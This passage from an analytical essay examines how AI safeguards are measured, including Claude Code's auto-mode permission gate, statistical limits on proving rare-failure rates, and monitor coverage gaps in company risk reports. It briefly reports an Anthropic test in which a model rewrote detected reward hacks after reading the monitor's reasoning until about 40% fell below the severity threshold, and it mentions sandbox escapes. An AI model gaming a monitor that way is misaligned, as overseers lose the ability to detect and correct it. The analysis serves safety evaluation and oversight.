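The same issue arises with the misuse safeguards on Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi calls them overeager but argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without them, so the practical alternative was using the weaker Claude Opus for every query. That is a good reason to accept the safeguards for now, but not to stop improving them. thezvi wants the share of queries that trigger them cut from roughly 5% to 1% and then 0.1%.

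### Making auto mode the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode. Enterprise customers would get the change later so their administrators could review it first. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other apps. It had set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

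An average user is a sensible comparison for a default, which mainly affects people who never change their settings. But a minority of users may be much more careful than the average. Suppose 10% of users stop 95% of dangerous commands and the rest stop 5%, for an average of 14%. If auto mode stops 89% for everyone, misses fall from 95 to 11 per hundred for most users but rise from 5 to 11 for careful users. Total harm still falls unless a missed command does more than 126 times as much harm for a careful user as for anyone else. That is possible if the careful users are the ones who run production systems, so Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes matters.

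Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Its article gives figures for manual approval on only two of them, the tester study and the comparison of real sessions. The article includes no human comparison for Apollo Research's attacks, and it compares the prompt-injection results with having no gate.

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity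 level.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags each mode. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions. If 6.3% of those contained serious harm, that would be 63 sessions. If it flagged 2,625 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% of those would also be 63, so the two modes would be equally harmful per session. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions ran in each mode or how many it flagged.

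The bias could also go the other way. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions, and the gap per action could be larger than the gap per session. Users chose their own mode, and accounts that share data may differ from those that don't, since the companies with the most to lose may be among those that refuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether the grading model's input revealed which mode a session had used, or how many sessions it graded. A gap of this size could be due to chance with 200 sessions in each group, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with 500.

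The decision still looks reasonable for ordinary users. The tester study, which doesn't have these selection problems, found a very large difference, and the real sessions showed a difference in the same direction. The evidence is much weaker for careful reviewers and for requests with unclear limits, where outside researchers found that an earlier version missed most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-deny rate with the announcement, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for the August version.

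### Catastrophes that testing can't rule out

For the worst outcomes, the formula multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and an ordinary test gives almost no information about that probability. Engineers debated this problem for aircraft software decades ago. The usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

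Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what a perfect test record is worth to someone with no other evidence. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then:

chance of no failure in the next t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a million sessions without a catastrophe, the chance of another million without one is 50%. The chance stays above 99% for only about the next 10,000 sessions. To be 99% sure of avoiding a catastrophe in the next million, a company would first need 99 million sessions without one.

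Evidence from before the test can help, and in the simplest version of their model it counts as extra hours of running without failure. But suppose a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and its developers can test it for only a thousand. The earlier evidence then has to be worth 999,000 hours, so nearly all of the confidence comes from what people believed before the test.

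Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a failure-free record from before the fix may no longer apply.

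In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also reject the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, so adding backup versions doesn't solve the problem.

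They allow one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A permission gate has some of this advantage, because developers can replay millions of recorded actions at once. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that fast testing raises other doubts, such as whether the test marks answers correctly. A gate's developers have the same problem with the people and models that label actions as dangerous or harmless.

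Even a small doubt of this kind can outweigh the measured rate. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a catastrophic miss has a probability of one in a million, and knows nothing about what happens if that is wrong. In the worst case, the average probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

That is 10,000 times the claimed rate. More test cases would not help unless they reduced the 1% doubt about the test itself.

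### What can support the decision instead

Measurement is still useful despite these limits. Littlewood and Strigini say in the 2011 article that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although others often cite them for one. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing a gate can readily establish a miss rate of 5% on a common kind of accident, but not a catastrophe rate of one in a billion.

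Developers can also point to earlier models they released safely. By the 1993 paper's formula, if the only evidence is n successes in a row, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten safe releases, that probability is about 92%, and the remaining 8% chance of failure is far too high if a failure could be catastrophic. The formula also assumes that the next release is like the earlier ones, and a more capable agent may not be.

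Limiting the agent's permissions is a stronger reply. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-control computers, recommends designing systems whose reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities engineers can't measure accurately. An agent without credentials for the production database can't delete it with an ordinary command, so the deployment decision depends less on how often a gate would miss that command. The company then has to show that the agent can't get the credentials some other way. That isn't guaranteed, as the sandbox escapes of 2026 showed, but the claim is narrower and engineers can test it directly.

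A missed action does less harm if it can be reversed. If restoring a backup turns a $20,000 loss into a $500 one, the expected harm falls as much as it would if the gate missed one-fortieth as many of those actions. The company needs to test the backups and make sure the agent can't delete them. Leaks can't be reversed this way, so the gate or the permissions have to prevent them.

A staged release starts with few users and expands as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this with auto mode, which began as an option and became the default one group of customers at a time. This works well for harms that a company can survive and learn from, but it helps much less with catastrophes. If each stage doubles the total number of sessions so far, the formula for clean running gives only a 50% chance of completing the next stage without a first failure. Growing the total by 10% at a time raises that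 chance to 91%, which is still poor if the first failure would be catastrophic.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest being open about this. A system could start with a less demanding requirement, and people could then debate whether the risk is acceptable as a social and political question, without claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

### What rules and company reports cover

The main European rules call for developers to test their safeguards but let them choose the measure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. It is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must evaluate how well their safeguards work, including under attack. The more their claim of acceptable risk depends on the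 safeguards, the more thorough the evaluation must be. They also need a safety margin in case people or models get around the safeguards.

These provisions of the code don't require a particular miss rate or false-deny rate. A developer may express its risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high". Beyond this estimate, the report to the EU's AI Office must explain why the risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For their most capable models, developers generally have to update the report at least every six months.

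This resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include what an error rate leaves out, such as why the test attacks resemble real misconduct. But a safety case without error rates is hard to check. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software while recognising that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still couldn't agree on how reliable a system was likely to be if its developers followed the recommended practices. The EU code could have the same problem.

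American state laws focus on reports and audits. California's SB 53, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish a framework that covers the use of outside parties to test safeguards, and to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without learning how often its monitors miss anything. In their own frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing only "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it only "when available and feasible".

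Company reports contain more numbers than the rules require, but readers can't easily combine them. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 give detected incidents as a share of monitored completions. A worse monitor would detect fewer incidents and make that figure look better. Charnock and colleagues cite a more useful result from an Anthropic test, in which the company's training monitor reliably detected about 90% of known cases of reward hacking (cheating to earn a higher score). When a model repeatedly rewrote the detected hacks after reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold.

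Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also breaks down coverage by type of traffic, which is close to what GovAI recommended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, lists the shares. The last column shows the end-to-end miss rate if the monitor misses 10% of the dangerous items it reads and nothing else reads them.

| Internal traffic | Share read | Missed end to end |
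|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | 100% | 10% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 77.5% |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% | 95.5% |
| Other programmatic traffic with tool use | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | over 99.9% |

The actual figures may be better, because more than one monitor can read the same traffic and a harmful project may involve many calls. Even so, improving a monitor that reads 0.2% of the traffic would achieve almost nothing. The same report revealed an even larger gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, so their miss rate was irrelevant for those chats.

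Reports can also be unclear about what a company tested. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 and corrected it three days later to say that the red team had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

### The minimum to publish

A published error rate should come with enough information for readers to judge whether it applies to their own case. The table lists the minimum and shows whether two of Anthropic's figures for auto mode meet it.

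| What to state | 17% missed (March 2026) | 89% blocked (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Version and setting | Both stages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated |
| What counts as dangerous | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | "Clearly dangerous", with no rule given |
| Source of the cases | Real sessions at Anthropic | Commands planted in a study |
| Number of distinct cases | 52 | Not stated (1,053 trials) |
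| 95% interval | Not stated (about 8% to 30%) | Not stated (87% to 91% if the trials are independent) |
| Whether developers tuned the gate on the cases | Yes | Not stated |
| False-deny rate at the same setting | 0.4% | Not stated |
| Effort by attackers (hours, attempts and knowledge) | None, because these were accidents | None |
| Coverage | Not stated | Not stated |

The intervals in brackets are calculated from the published counts. A monitor's error rate also needs the time from the action to the response.

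The March figure comes with most of this information and the August figure with much less, although it supported a larger decision. Neither comes with coverage, so a reader can't convert either into the end-to-end rate needed for the harm calculation.
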